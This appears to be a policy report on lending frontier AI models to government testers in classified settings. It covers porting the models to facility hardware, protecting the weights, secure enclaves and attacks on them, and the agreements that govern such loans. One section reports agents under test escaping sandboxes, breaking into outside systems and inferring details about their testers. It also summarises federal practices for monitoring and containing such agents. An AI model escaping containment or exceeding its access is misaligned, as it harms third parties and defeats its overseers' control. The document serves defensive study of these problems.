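Getting the package onto the isolated network is slower. Security staff have to scan the drives, check the hash and review the code. The facility normally has to approve new software before running it on a classified system, and later changes to the serving code may need another approval. Drives that have been connected to such a system generally can't leave the facility, so the developer is unlikely to get them back.

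### Making the copy behave like the original

The facility needs enough chips that can run the developer's software. Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips, each combining an Nvidia graphics processor with an Arm-based central processor. Most servers use Intel or AMD central processors, and engineers must rebuild software compiled for those before it will run on Arm. That should be manageable, because the graphics processors do most of the model's calculations and many AI companies already use Nvidia's.

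A model that runs on the developer's own chips is much harder to move. Google, for example, runs its Gemini models largely on its own tensor processing units (TPUs), and code written for those doesn't run on Nvidia hardware. Engineers can adapt the code, but they may have to rewrite the parts that matter most for speed, and the adapted model may run slower or give slightly different answers. The government can instead install the developer's chips in a cleared facility, which takes money, building work and people who know how to run them. It can also leave the model in a data centre that already has the chips and get part of that building cleared, but this is a shared environment rather than a full transfer. None of these options is likely to be ready for a pre-release test unless work began long before. A developer that already maintains an Nvidia version for other customers would avoid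 most of these problems.

Once the model runs, the testers have to check it against the developer's system. The two may produce different text even with random choice switched off, because different chips may round numbers or add them up in a different order. This changes the token probabilities very slightly and occasionally changes which token the model outputs. If that happened once in every 1,000 tokens, a 2,000-token answer would have a 13.5% chance of matching exactly (0.999²⁰⁰⁰).

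Comparing scores is more useful but takes a lot of questions. If each system answers its own random sample of *n* questions and gets a share *p* of them right, the standard error of the difference between the scores is

√(2p(1 − p) / n)

If two systems each answer 500 questions and score around 70%, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2.9 percentage points, so a gap of up to 5.7 points could be due to chance. Narrowing that margin to two points would take about 4,000 questions per system. Giving both systems the same questions helps because neither can get an easier set.

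Token probabilities are quicker to compare. The developer supplies some ordinary text and the probability its own system gives to each token, and the facility runs the same text through its copy. A difference between 0.62 and 0.61 is probably rounding, but many differences as large as 0.62 against 0.35 would suggest a wrong setting, a damaged file or a mismatched tokenizer. A text of 10,000 tokens provides 10,000 comparisons in a few seconds. This comparison doesn't test the agent software, so the testers should also repeat some long tasks for which the developer has supplied its own results.

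### Testing, releasing the results and deleting the copy

Something will probably break during the tests, and the people who understand the software work for the developer. If they have security clearances, they can come in and fix it. Otherwise, the facility's staff have to describe the fault to them without revealing the test question that caused it. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI offered the laboratories researchers with security clearances to review uses of its models and advise on safety. A testing agreement could also provide for engineers with clearances.

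The results also need a security review before release. A transcript may contain Restricted Data, and even a table of scores can reveal secrets. But a developer that learns only that its model failed can't do much about it. The reviewers have to release enough detail for the developer to act on without revealing secrets, such as the list of warning signs that NNSA gave Anthropic.

When the testing ends, the facility has to find and delete every copy of the weights, including any in backups, temporary files and fine-tuned versions. If the weights were encrypted in storage, destroying the key makes any forgotten encrypted copies useless, but decrypted copies would still work. The developer can ask for a signed record of the deletion or send a cleared employee to watch. Neither proves that no copy survives, so the developer still has to trust the facility to some extent. The model at Los Alamos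 was there for continued use, so that case doesn't show how a facility would return or delete a borrowed model.

### How long a transfer might take

Negotiating the agreement, approving the software, adapting it to the chips and clearing the results are likely to take much longer than copying and carrying the files. At Los Alamos, about seven months passed between the agreement and the announcement of classified use, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-5. The process could probably be faster, since nobody there was trying to beat a release date and the laboratory was also moving the computer to another network.

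A first transfer would still be hard to fit into the 30 days that Trump's June 2026 executive order asks developers to allow for government review before release. The government also had no framework for that review at the end of June, according to Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

The facility can do much of the slow work before the new model exists. It can sign a standing agreement, approve the developer's software and practise with an older model. If the new model has the same design, staff may need only to bring in its weights and repeat the checks. That might take days or a couple of weeks instead of months, although no government has published figures for a repeat transfer. This potential time saving is the strongest argument for the permanent tooling that Biden ordered.

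### The facilities ordered in NSPM-11

The memorandum that replaced NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), orders several measures that could make transfers easier, though most have other purposes. In section 4(b), Trump gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to produce a roadmap for advanced computing across the national security agencies. The roadmap should include high-security facilities able to run the next generation of AI systems at scale and, if Congress provides the money, an "AI test range for national security use cases". The memorandum doesn't define the range, which could be a place to try out AI for military and intelligence work and need not be equipped to measure whether a commercial model would help someone build a weapon.

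Section 4(f) set a deadline of 3 October for starting "joint AI data and model exchanges, accessible across multiple enclaves". An enclave here seems to mean a separately protected network, such as one for top secret work, not the hardware-isolated computing of the same name. An exchange would presumably let one agency use a model that another had already approved and adapted, without repeating some of the slowest steps. The stated purpose is "mission applications", which means using the models rather than testing them. Testers might benefit too, but a developer that has lent an unreleased model to one laboratory may not want it shared among several agencies.

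Other parts of the memorandum affect testing less directly. Under section 4(c), agencies were to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These may include help with vetting staff, which could get more of the developers' engineers cleared. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but the White House allows exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements".

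Under the policy on control, agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or substantially alter an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Holding the weights is one way to do this. The requirement makes sense for a system in use, but a developer lending an unreleased model for a few weeks would probably want to be able to shut it off. A facility designed for the military's needs may require different controls before it can borrow models.

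Both deadlines have passed, and there seems to be no public account of the roadmap, the test range or the exchanges. Agencies could have completed some of this in secret. Vox reported in April 2026 that Los Alamos planned to open two new AI supercomputers that summer, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science, but those plans came before NSPM-11.

CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are more directly about testing. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* says the companies' models will undergo tests in classified environments, while NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says only that the agreements support such tests. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, so staff who already have the right clearances could do the classified work. NIST doesn't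 say whether the models would arrive as weights or stay in a cleared cloud.

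## Protecting the weights, the test questions and the outside world

When a government tests a proprietary model, the developer wants to keep its weights from being stolen and the government wants to keep its test questions secret. Both also have to stop the model from breaking into computers outside the test. These aims can conflict, because a developer that guards its weights by monitoring everything the testers type will also see the questions.

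### What a developer risks

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and listed seven security risks that a developer takes when it lets outsiders test a closed model:

- model theft, in which someone copies the weights or trains an imitation on the model's answers (distillation)
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model
- model manipulation, such as adding a backdoor or removing safeguards
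- jailbreaks and other ways around the safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- credential compromise, in which someone steals a tester's password or access key
- access persistence, in which a tester's access stays open after the test should have ended.

They then rated how much each kind of access adds to each risk. "High" means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" access helps an attacker but isn't the main route, and "low" access contributes little. These are some of the ratings, with a dash where they gave none:

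| What the tester can do | Model theft | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read outputs | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Read the weights and activations | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Change the weights and activations | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| See the training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
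| See evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Access to read the weights rates high for the risk of theft because a copy is an exact replica of the model. Access through prompts alone rates medium because the model's answers can be used to train an imitation, a method called distillation. Access to the infrastructure rates high for the risk of persistence because it is the hardest kind to detect and revoke. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model the most dangerous access overall, since the changes can stay in the model and affect everyone who uses it later.

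They call the ratings indicative, and a few are debatable. Someone who can change the weights directly can probably read them too, so a medium rating for theft seems low. The high rating for jailbreaks through prompts is also a little odd, since finding jailbreaks is often the tester's job. The main danger in that case is that the method leaks before the developer fixes the problem.

The Google-supported ratings are for private evaluators, but most of the risks would be much the same with government testers, whose passwords can also be stolen and used. Hurel and colleagues also give an example of the risk of lending weights. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers without restricting access to the files, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

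Charnock and colleagues also describe subtler leaks. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A government centre that tests every major developer's models would have the same problem.

The matrix covers the government's secrets in much less detail. Hurel and colleagues warn that test methods and findings could leak, but they don't rate the risk that the developer learns the test questions. They also concentrate on harm that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and mostly leave aside models that misbehave on their own.

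### How strong an attacker to plan for

A common scale for the security of weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. Its five levels depend on the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
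| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

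No leading developer or government test facility seems to have published an independent rating on this scale. But when Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures were meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, which is roughly level 3. A frontier model's weights are an obvious target for states as well.

Classified facilities have guards, vetted staff and isolated networks, so they probably resist outside hackers better than an ordinary company. But insiders have beaten these defences. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a cleared contractor, copied a large number of secret files from the NSA.

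Even a well-guarded facility adds some risk, because it holds a second copy of the weights. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing the developer's copy and a 1% chance of stealing the government's. If both copies exist for a year, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or about 3%. If the government keeps its copy for only four weeks, that copy adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the year's risk. These invented figures show why a developer should care almost as much about how promptly the government deletes its copy as about how well it guards it.

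### Ordinary controls and their limits

Most of the controls for a borrowed model are older than modern AI. The developer encrypts the weights, and the two sides can split the key so that neither can open the files alone. One way to split it uses a straight line. If the key is 5,000, the developer draws a line with a height of 5,000 at zero and a random slope, say 300. The line's heights at one, two and three are 5,300, 5,600 and 5,900, and each is a share of the key. Anyone with two shares can draw the line and find the key from its height at zero. One share isn't enough, because countless lines pass through a single point. Real systems use much larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key.

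With two shares, the developer and the government can each prevent the model from being opened. A third share, held by someone both trust, helps if one side loses its share, but it also lets the government and the third party open the model without the developer.

Encryption protects the weights only in storage. To run the model, an ordinary server has to decrypt them in its memory, where a technician who controls the server may be able to copy them.

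An isolated network keeps outside hackers from reaching the weights and test questions, and keeps the model off the internet. Staff can bring files in on drives or through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. But isolation doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, so the facility also has to disable spare ports and control what people carry.

Two-person approval makes insider theft harder. Suppose 20 people have access to the weights, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal them. The chance that at least one is willing is about 2%. If copying the weights requires two people's approval, a theft needs two willing insiders, and the chance that there are at least two is about 0.02%. The real benefit is likely to be smaller, because one insider can recruit or deceive another. Charnock and colleagues also suggest dividing duties.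 For example, a facility might bar the person who runs a test from approving what leaves the building.

The facility can also limit outgoing data, which works well for weights because they are so large. At 10 GB a day, removing 1 TB would take

1,000 GB ÷ 10 GB per day = 100 days

That is longer than most tests. A thief could halve the time by rounding the weights from eight bits to four. The facility could respond by lowering the cap, because test results take up little space. At about four bytes a token, 30,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each come to only 240 MB.

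White-box results are much larger. A model with 100 layers, each with 10,000 two-byte activations per token, produces 2 MB of data per token, so 10 GB covers only 5,000 tokens. White-box testers would therefore have to do most of their analysis inside the facility and take out only the conclusions.

A data cap does little to protect small files. A thousand secret test questions might take up less than 1 MB, and an encryption key needs only a few dozen bytes. Ten gigabytes of answers a day would also be plenty for distillation. The facility therefore has to review the contents of outgoing files as well as their size.

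Logs help the two sides find out later what happened. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that anyone who alters an old entry also has to alter all the later ones. If the developer keeps a copy of the latest hash, it can detect the change. The developer can hold this hash without seeing the log, which matters when the log contains nuclear questions. But the developer then has to rely on the government to read the log and report anything suspicious.

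Hurel and colleagues recommend that accounts expire automatically and that contracts require data to be destroyed. Whenever the facility copies borrowed weights, it should record the copy so that it knows what to delete at the end.

### A test inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is meant to close the gap that ordinary encryption leaves while the model is running. The hardware keeps the enclave's memory encrypted or otherwise shielded, so that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read it. A test would go roughly like this:

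1. The operator starts the machine. Before each layer of software runs, the hardware calculates its hash and combines it with a running record. A change to any layer changes the final record. Engineers call this measured start-up.
2. The developer and the government each send the enclave a random number and ask for attestation. The hardware signs a report containing the record and the number, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The random number shows that nobody has replayed an old report.
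3. Each side checks the signature and compares the record with the software it approved. If they match, the developer sends the key to the weights and the government sends the key to the questions. Each key travels in a form that only this enclave can decrypt.
4. The encrypted weights and questions arrive. The enclave decrypts them inside its protected memory and runs the test.
5. The program releases only the outputs that both sides agreed to. The government might get the full transcripts, and the developer a single score.
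6. The enclave shuts down and erases its keys and decrypted data.

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program is harmless. A dishonest tester could write a program that hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking results, and a dishonest developer could smuggle out the test questions the same way. Both sides therefore have to read the code before approving it, and they need staff who would notice such a trick.

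An enclave also makes some other controls harder to use. Hurel and colleagues suggest that developers review testers' queries for signs of distillation. A developer can't do this if the enclave hides the queries, although the approved program could limit how many testers send.

### The OpenMined pilots

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for joint computing on confidential data, tried this procedure in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that, to their knowledge, this was the first practical test of Nvidia's H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD central processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

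The partners used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's model and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of UK AISI's questions, so no real secrets were at risk. Each side also provided a fake version of its material in the same format. A researcher wrote the test program using the fakes, and both organisations reviewed and signed it. The "secret" versions then went into the enclave, and only the researcher who had started the test received the result.

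Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the remaining 27 minutes or so agreeing on what to run. If a tester revised the program 20 times and each revision took as long to approve, the approvals would take about nine hours. That is tolerable in a four-week test, but only if both organisations have someone available each time. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all the parties to be online at once.

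Trask and colleagues don't say how much the pilot cost. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a two-year, $10.9 million grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The grant covers OpenMined's wider work on enclaves for testing frontier models, so it is a rough guide to the cost of developing the method rather than of running one test. The computing overhead should be modest, since Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from Nvidia's enclaves at under 5%.

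The pilot was far too small to show that the method works for a frontier model. Even the largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters and fits easily on one H100, while a one-terabyte model would need at least 13 H100s constantly exchanging data. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of these exchanges could leak information about the model. The outside researcher could also see the model's architecture, which did no harm with GPT-2 but would worry a developer with an unreleased model.

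OpenMined has since tried the method with a proprietary model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two tests that used unpublished prompts. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, ran the first, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran the second. OpenMined says the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses. This is a much better demonstration than the one in 2024, because both sides had confidential material at stake.

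The pilots still fall some way short of testing a developer's strongest unreleased model. Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and "frontier-class" is OpenMined's own description. The enclaves were on Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on Google's hardware to keep their prompts from Google. The pilots suggest that Google can run at least this Gemini model on graphics processors as well as on its own chips.

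CAISI is interested in this approach. Under a cooperative research agreement (CRADA) that NIST announced in March 2026, CAISI and OpenMined will study ways to test AI systems when the model, data or questions must stay confidential, including for national security reasons (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). NIST hasn't said that CAISI will use the approach on an unreleased frontier model. Testing a model's nuclear knowledge would also require an enclave approved for Restricted Data.

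### Attacks on enclave hardware

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to get secrets out of enclaves. Trask and colleagues mention side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing, and fault injection, which makes the hardware malfunction in a way that helps the attacker. They argue that these discoveries helped the technology mature. This is true of flaws that a manufacturer can repair, but some more recent attacks exploit the basic design.

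*BadRAM* (2024) used about $10 of equipment to make a memory module misreport its size. This let an attacker get around AMD's memory protection and forge an attestation report. AMD released a firmware update to block it. *TEE.fail* (2025), by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, is harder to fix. The researchers built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The processors they attacked always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so they could work out secrets from the repeated patterns. In some cases, they recovered the keys that sign attestation reports, and showed that this could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's graphics processors.

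A stolen attestation key is especially serious because the attacker can use it to sign a report for an unprotected machine. The developer would see a valid signature and the expected software, and would send that machine the key that decrypts the weights.

Both attacks require physical access to the machine, and chip makers generally don't promise that their enclaves will stop such attacks. An up-to-date enclave still gives useful protection against remote hackers, other customers of the same cloud and most ordinary administrators, but much less against the people who own the building. The developer therefore relies partly on the government's honesty to protect its weights if the test runs in a government facility, and the government relies partly on the developer's honesty to protect its test questions if the test runs at the developer's site.

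The two sides can reduce the problem with seals, cameras and joint inspections of the server, and by accepting attestation only from processors they have inspected. They could also have a third party host the server. An enclave is best seen as an addition to these fairly ordinary physical security measures. For a test at level 4 or 5 on RAND's scale, neither side should rely on the enclave alone.

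### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026 developers admitted that some agents under test had got into other people's computers. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October. He counts over 80, and says about half of the incidents reached an outside party, including Hugging Face, an Australian government health portal and a security company. Mitiga sells incident-response services, and his higher count depends on what he considers an incident, but the developers' own disclosures show that the problem is real.

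The failures differed in kind. At Anthropic, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. In that situation, a model told to attack a simulated company may attack a real one it can reach. Better behaviour by the model might have limited the damage, but the basic fault was in the set-up, and checking the connection before the test would have revealed it.

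In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet, but the agents got out. This is a harder problem because the test measured hacking skill, and a skilled hacker might get through the barrier. A facility that tests such models needs barriers, such as a network with no physical connection to the outside, that don't depend on software the agent can attack.

These incidents seem to be rare as a share of all tests. Lebanon24, summarising a sponsored article from the technology site BleepingComputer, reports that one laboratory found six in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who ran 30,000 agent tasks would have about a 72% chance of at least one incident. A government's rate could be quite different, since it depends on the model, the task and the safeguards. Laboratories may also have missed some incidents. According to TechRadar,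 a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there.

An agent can also learn about its testers without leaving the test environment. In April 2026 UK AISI reported on an experiment that ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running untrusted software. Despite UK AISI's precautions, the agent identified it by name, inferred one operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. In a classified test, such leftover information could itself be secret. A model could also use it to recognise that it is being tested.

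### The federal incident practices

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI helped write them, drawing partly on its own experience of secure testing. The practices apply mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA said they are particularly for unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". Many of the models that government testers ask for fit that description.

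The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident the computer system is the target. The definition also covers harm outside computing, such as an unauthorised payment or misuse of a physical machine. The agencies have a separate term for near-misses, which could help testers learn from a failure before it hurts anyone.

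The practices begin with preparation. Operators should give an agent only the access it needs, use machines that, where possible, they discard after one test, and allow connections only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. They should take particular care over any channel through which an agent could copy its own weights or run a model out of sight. The agencies also tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations, which is sensible after the summer's incidents. Senior leaders should approve the risk before a test starts.

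During the test, operators should monitor the model's reasoning and outputs as well as the computer and the network, and keep the monitoring systems out of the agent's reach. They can plant canaries, which are decoy files or accounts that raise an alarm if an agent touches them. If something goes wrong, the system should automatically stop the agent. The operators should pause similar agents, cancel any passwords or keys the agent obtained and look for anything it left behind. Before restarting, they should check that the repaired controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

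Federal agencies advise operators to preserve the model's weights and the test environment after an incident, as far as an investigation requires. This conflicts with the usual terms for borrowed weights, because the developer will want the government to delete its copy when the test ends. A loan agreement could allow the government to keep a sealed copy for a fixed time after an incident, with the key split between the two sides. Without such a clause, following the federal advice could breach the contract. The agencies also recommend sharing timelines and transcripts with the affected parties, but after a classified test somebody would first have to remove any secrets from them.

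The definition also leaves out actions that an attacker caused, for instance by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. Someone investigating a break-in may not know at first whether the agent was following hidden instructions or acting on its own. The first steps should be the same in both cases, so an operator would do well to follow the practices without waiting to find out. The Mitiga executive also objects that the agencies recommend monitoring the model, its software, the host machine and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent often acts. He adds that the advice isn't written for the outside organisations that agents break into, which may be the first to notice.

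NIST has acknowledged that much of this is unfinished. At a NIST workshop in May, participants warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also said investigators may struggle to reproduce an incident, because a model can respond differently each time. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main incident response guide to cover AI and is considering a separate part for misuse and malfunctions. The October practices are voluntary for now, although National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care.

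## Agreements under which developers share models voluntarily

CAISI and UK AISI depend mostly on developers' consent, so developers lend models on negotiated terms. CAISI has announced several agreements since 2024 but hasn't published their text. Still, the risks of lending a model are known well enough to work out what an agreement has to cover, and US law already sets some of the terms.

### What a loan has to settle

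| Term | What the developer will probably want | What the testers will probably want |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and permitted use | A list of named tests | Freedom to follow up a surprising result |
| Who may see the model | A few named people | Experts from other agencies, and contractors |
| Secrecy | No details of the model to leave the test | Permission to warn other agencies and allies |
| Ownership of results | Rights to any altered copy and to findings about its product | Rights to the questions, test software and scores |
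| Publication | A review before release, or a veto | The right to publish unfavourable findings |
| Liability | Compensation if the model leaks | No open-ended promise to pay |
| Retention and deletion | Deletion by a fixed date, with proof | A copy for repeating the test or investigating an incident |

The permitted use is probably the most important term, because a model that can carry out a cyberattack in a test can also carry out a real one. Suppose a tester at the NSA uses a shared model to look for flaws in widely used software and finds one that nobody knew about. The software's maker would want to fix the flaw, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep it secret and use it to break into foreign networks. An agreement that permits "cyber evaluation" doesn't settle whether the agency may do so. A better agreement would limit the government to measuring the model's abilities and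 state whom the testers must tell about any real flaw.

The developer also needs to know who the testers are. NIST says evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests and give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. This gives CAISI expertise it would otherwise lack, but it means that a developer sharing a model with a small standards centre may also be sharing it with the security agencies. Access can vary with the test. OpenAI gives its private evaluators what each assessment needs, which can include source code, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

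The Antideficiency Act leaves a US agency little room to negotiate liability. The agency generally can't commit money that Congress hasn't provided, which rules out an open-ended promise to cover a developer's losses. Even if CAISI could make such a promise, its entire annual budget of $10 million would cover only 1% of a $1 billion loss from a leak.

If a model shared with the government were stolen, the developer could still sue for breach of contract, and the government normally pays such judgments from a separate fund. But the developer would have to show that the thief took the government's copy and not the developer's own. The developer could mark the government's copy by making tiny changes to a few weights, although a thief might erase the mark by rounding the weights.

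### Memoranda, non-disclosure agreements and CRADAs

A memorandum of understanding records what each side intends to do. Its legal force depends on the wording, and agencies often state that their memoranda create no legal duties. Without such duties, a memorandum is quick to sign, which helps when a model is due for release in a month. But the developer can also stop sharing models at any time, and a promise of secrecy may need a separate contract or a statute to make it enforceable.

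A non-disclosure agreement is a binding promise to keep particular information secret. A federal agency often can't sign a company's standard agreement. It can't promise to withhold records that the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires it to release, and an agreement that binds federal employees must preserve their right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general.

Congress created the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, in 1986 so that federal laboratories could work with companies. CAISI's agreement with OpenMined is a CRADA. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and buildings, but it can't give the company money. The law forbids the agency to disclose trade secrets it gets from the company through the joint work. The agency may also keep the results confidential for up to five years if they would have been trade secrets had they come from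 the company.

Five years of confidentiality could keep a finding about a dangerous model secret until nobody used the model any more. The agency doesn't have to grant this protection, so the two sides can agree at the start on what the agency will publish.

A CRADA also sets out who owns inventions and who can use them. The company normally owns what its own staff invent and can choose to take an exclusive licence, within an agreed field, to what the government's staff invent. The government keeps the right to use the inventions for its own purposes. If CAISI's staff devised a better safeguard while testing one developer's model, an exclusive licence could keep it from that developer's rivals.

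Companies have enforced the secrecy terms of cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) in court. In *Spectrum Sciences v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims found that the Air Force had breached one by passing a company's proprietary information to its competitors.

### The Trade Secrets Act and freedom of information

Even if an agreement has no confidentiality terms, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Offenders lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The Act should easily cover weights that a developer keeps secret.

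The Act has two gaps that matter for model testing. It punishes disclosure, so an agency that kept a model and used it privately might not violate the Act. It also applies to federal officers and employees, and generally not to contractors. Private contractors run Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, so many of the scientists best qualified to test a model's nuclear knowledge probably aren't covered. They can still be prosecuted for stealing trade secrets, but a developer would also want each of them to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

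A developer can't sue for damages under the Trade Secrets Act, but it can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing its information, as the Supreme Court accepted in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). To do so, it must learn of the release in time.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask for federal records, but its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from someone outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. A developer should therefore get an assurance in writing and mark what it hands over as confidential. Agencies normally have to notify a company before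 releasing information it has marked confidential, and give it time to object.

The exemption applies much more clearly to the weights than to the test results. CAISI produces its own scores, so it hasn't "obtained" them from the developer, although a report may reveal information that it did obtain. Other exemptions cover classified records and internal advice. Under a CRADA, the five-year protection can cover the results. With only a memorandum, the two sides would benefit from deciding before the test which findings the government may release, because the outcome under FOIA may not be what either expects.

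### Lending weights to another country's testers

US export controls can require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. They can also apply inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen there can count as exporting it to that person's country. A developer therefore has to consider the testers' nationalities as well as the computers' location.

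In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule that specifically covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but not models whose weights were already public. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. More general export controls remain, including restrictions on particular buyers and military uses, and the department can require an individual company to get a licence for a particular export.

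Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Taken literally, that would have barred nearly everyone at UK AISI from using the models, even through an API, which should ordinarily raise fewer export problems than a copy of the weights.

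### CAISI's agreements since 2024

On 29 August 2024 CAISI announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The memoranda set up a framework for CAISI to receive each company's major new models before and after release, and to work with the companies on how to measure and reduce the risks. Later that year CAISI and UK AISI published joint reports that described in some detail their tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and the results.

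The May 2026 agreements added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary's instructions. These included the deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta, which also trains large models, isn't among the five developers with agreements.

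Much of what the public knows about these agreements comes from a few sentences in NIST's announcement. Its count of more than 40 evaluations includes tests both before and after release, so it doesn't show how often CAISI had a model early enough to influence the launch. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests they don't always do so, and it is unclear whether the agreements require it. NIST also doesn't say whether any classified tests have taken place under the agreements.

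CAISI's legal position is also weak because, as of May 2026, no statute had made it permanent, although some members of Congress had drafted bills to do so. Closing the centre would not cancel the secrecy promises if NIST or the Commerce Department made them, but it could scatter the staff who know what was promised and where the copies are.

### UK AISI's agreements

The British government has published memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025) and OpenAI (July 2025), but these are broad, non-binding statements of intent that also cover public services and economic growth. They include promises of closer work with UK AISI but no details of how it should handle an unreleased model. Those details are in unpublished agreements.

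British law gives developers protection similar to the fourth exemption in the US FOIA. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information that a public body received in confidence, if releasing it would let someone sue successfully. A separate exemption covers trade secrets and harm to commercial interests, but officials must weigh it against the public interest in disclosure.

In April 2024 the US and British governments signed a memorandum on testing models together, and CAISI and UK AISI ran joint tests several times. But each has its own agreements with developers, so a developer can give a model to one government and not the other.

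### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

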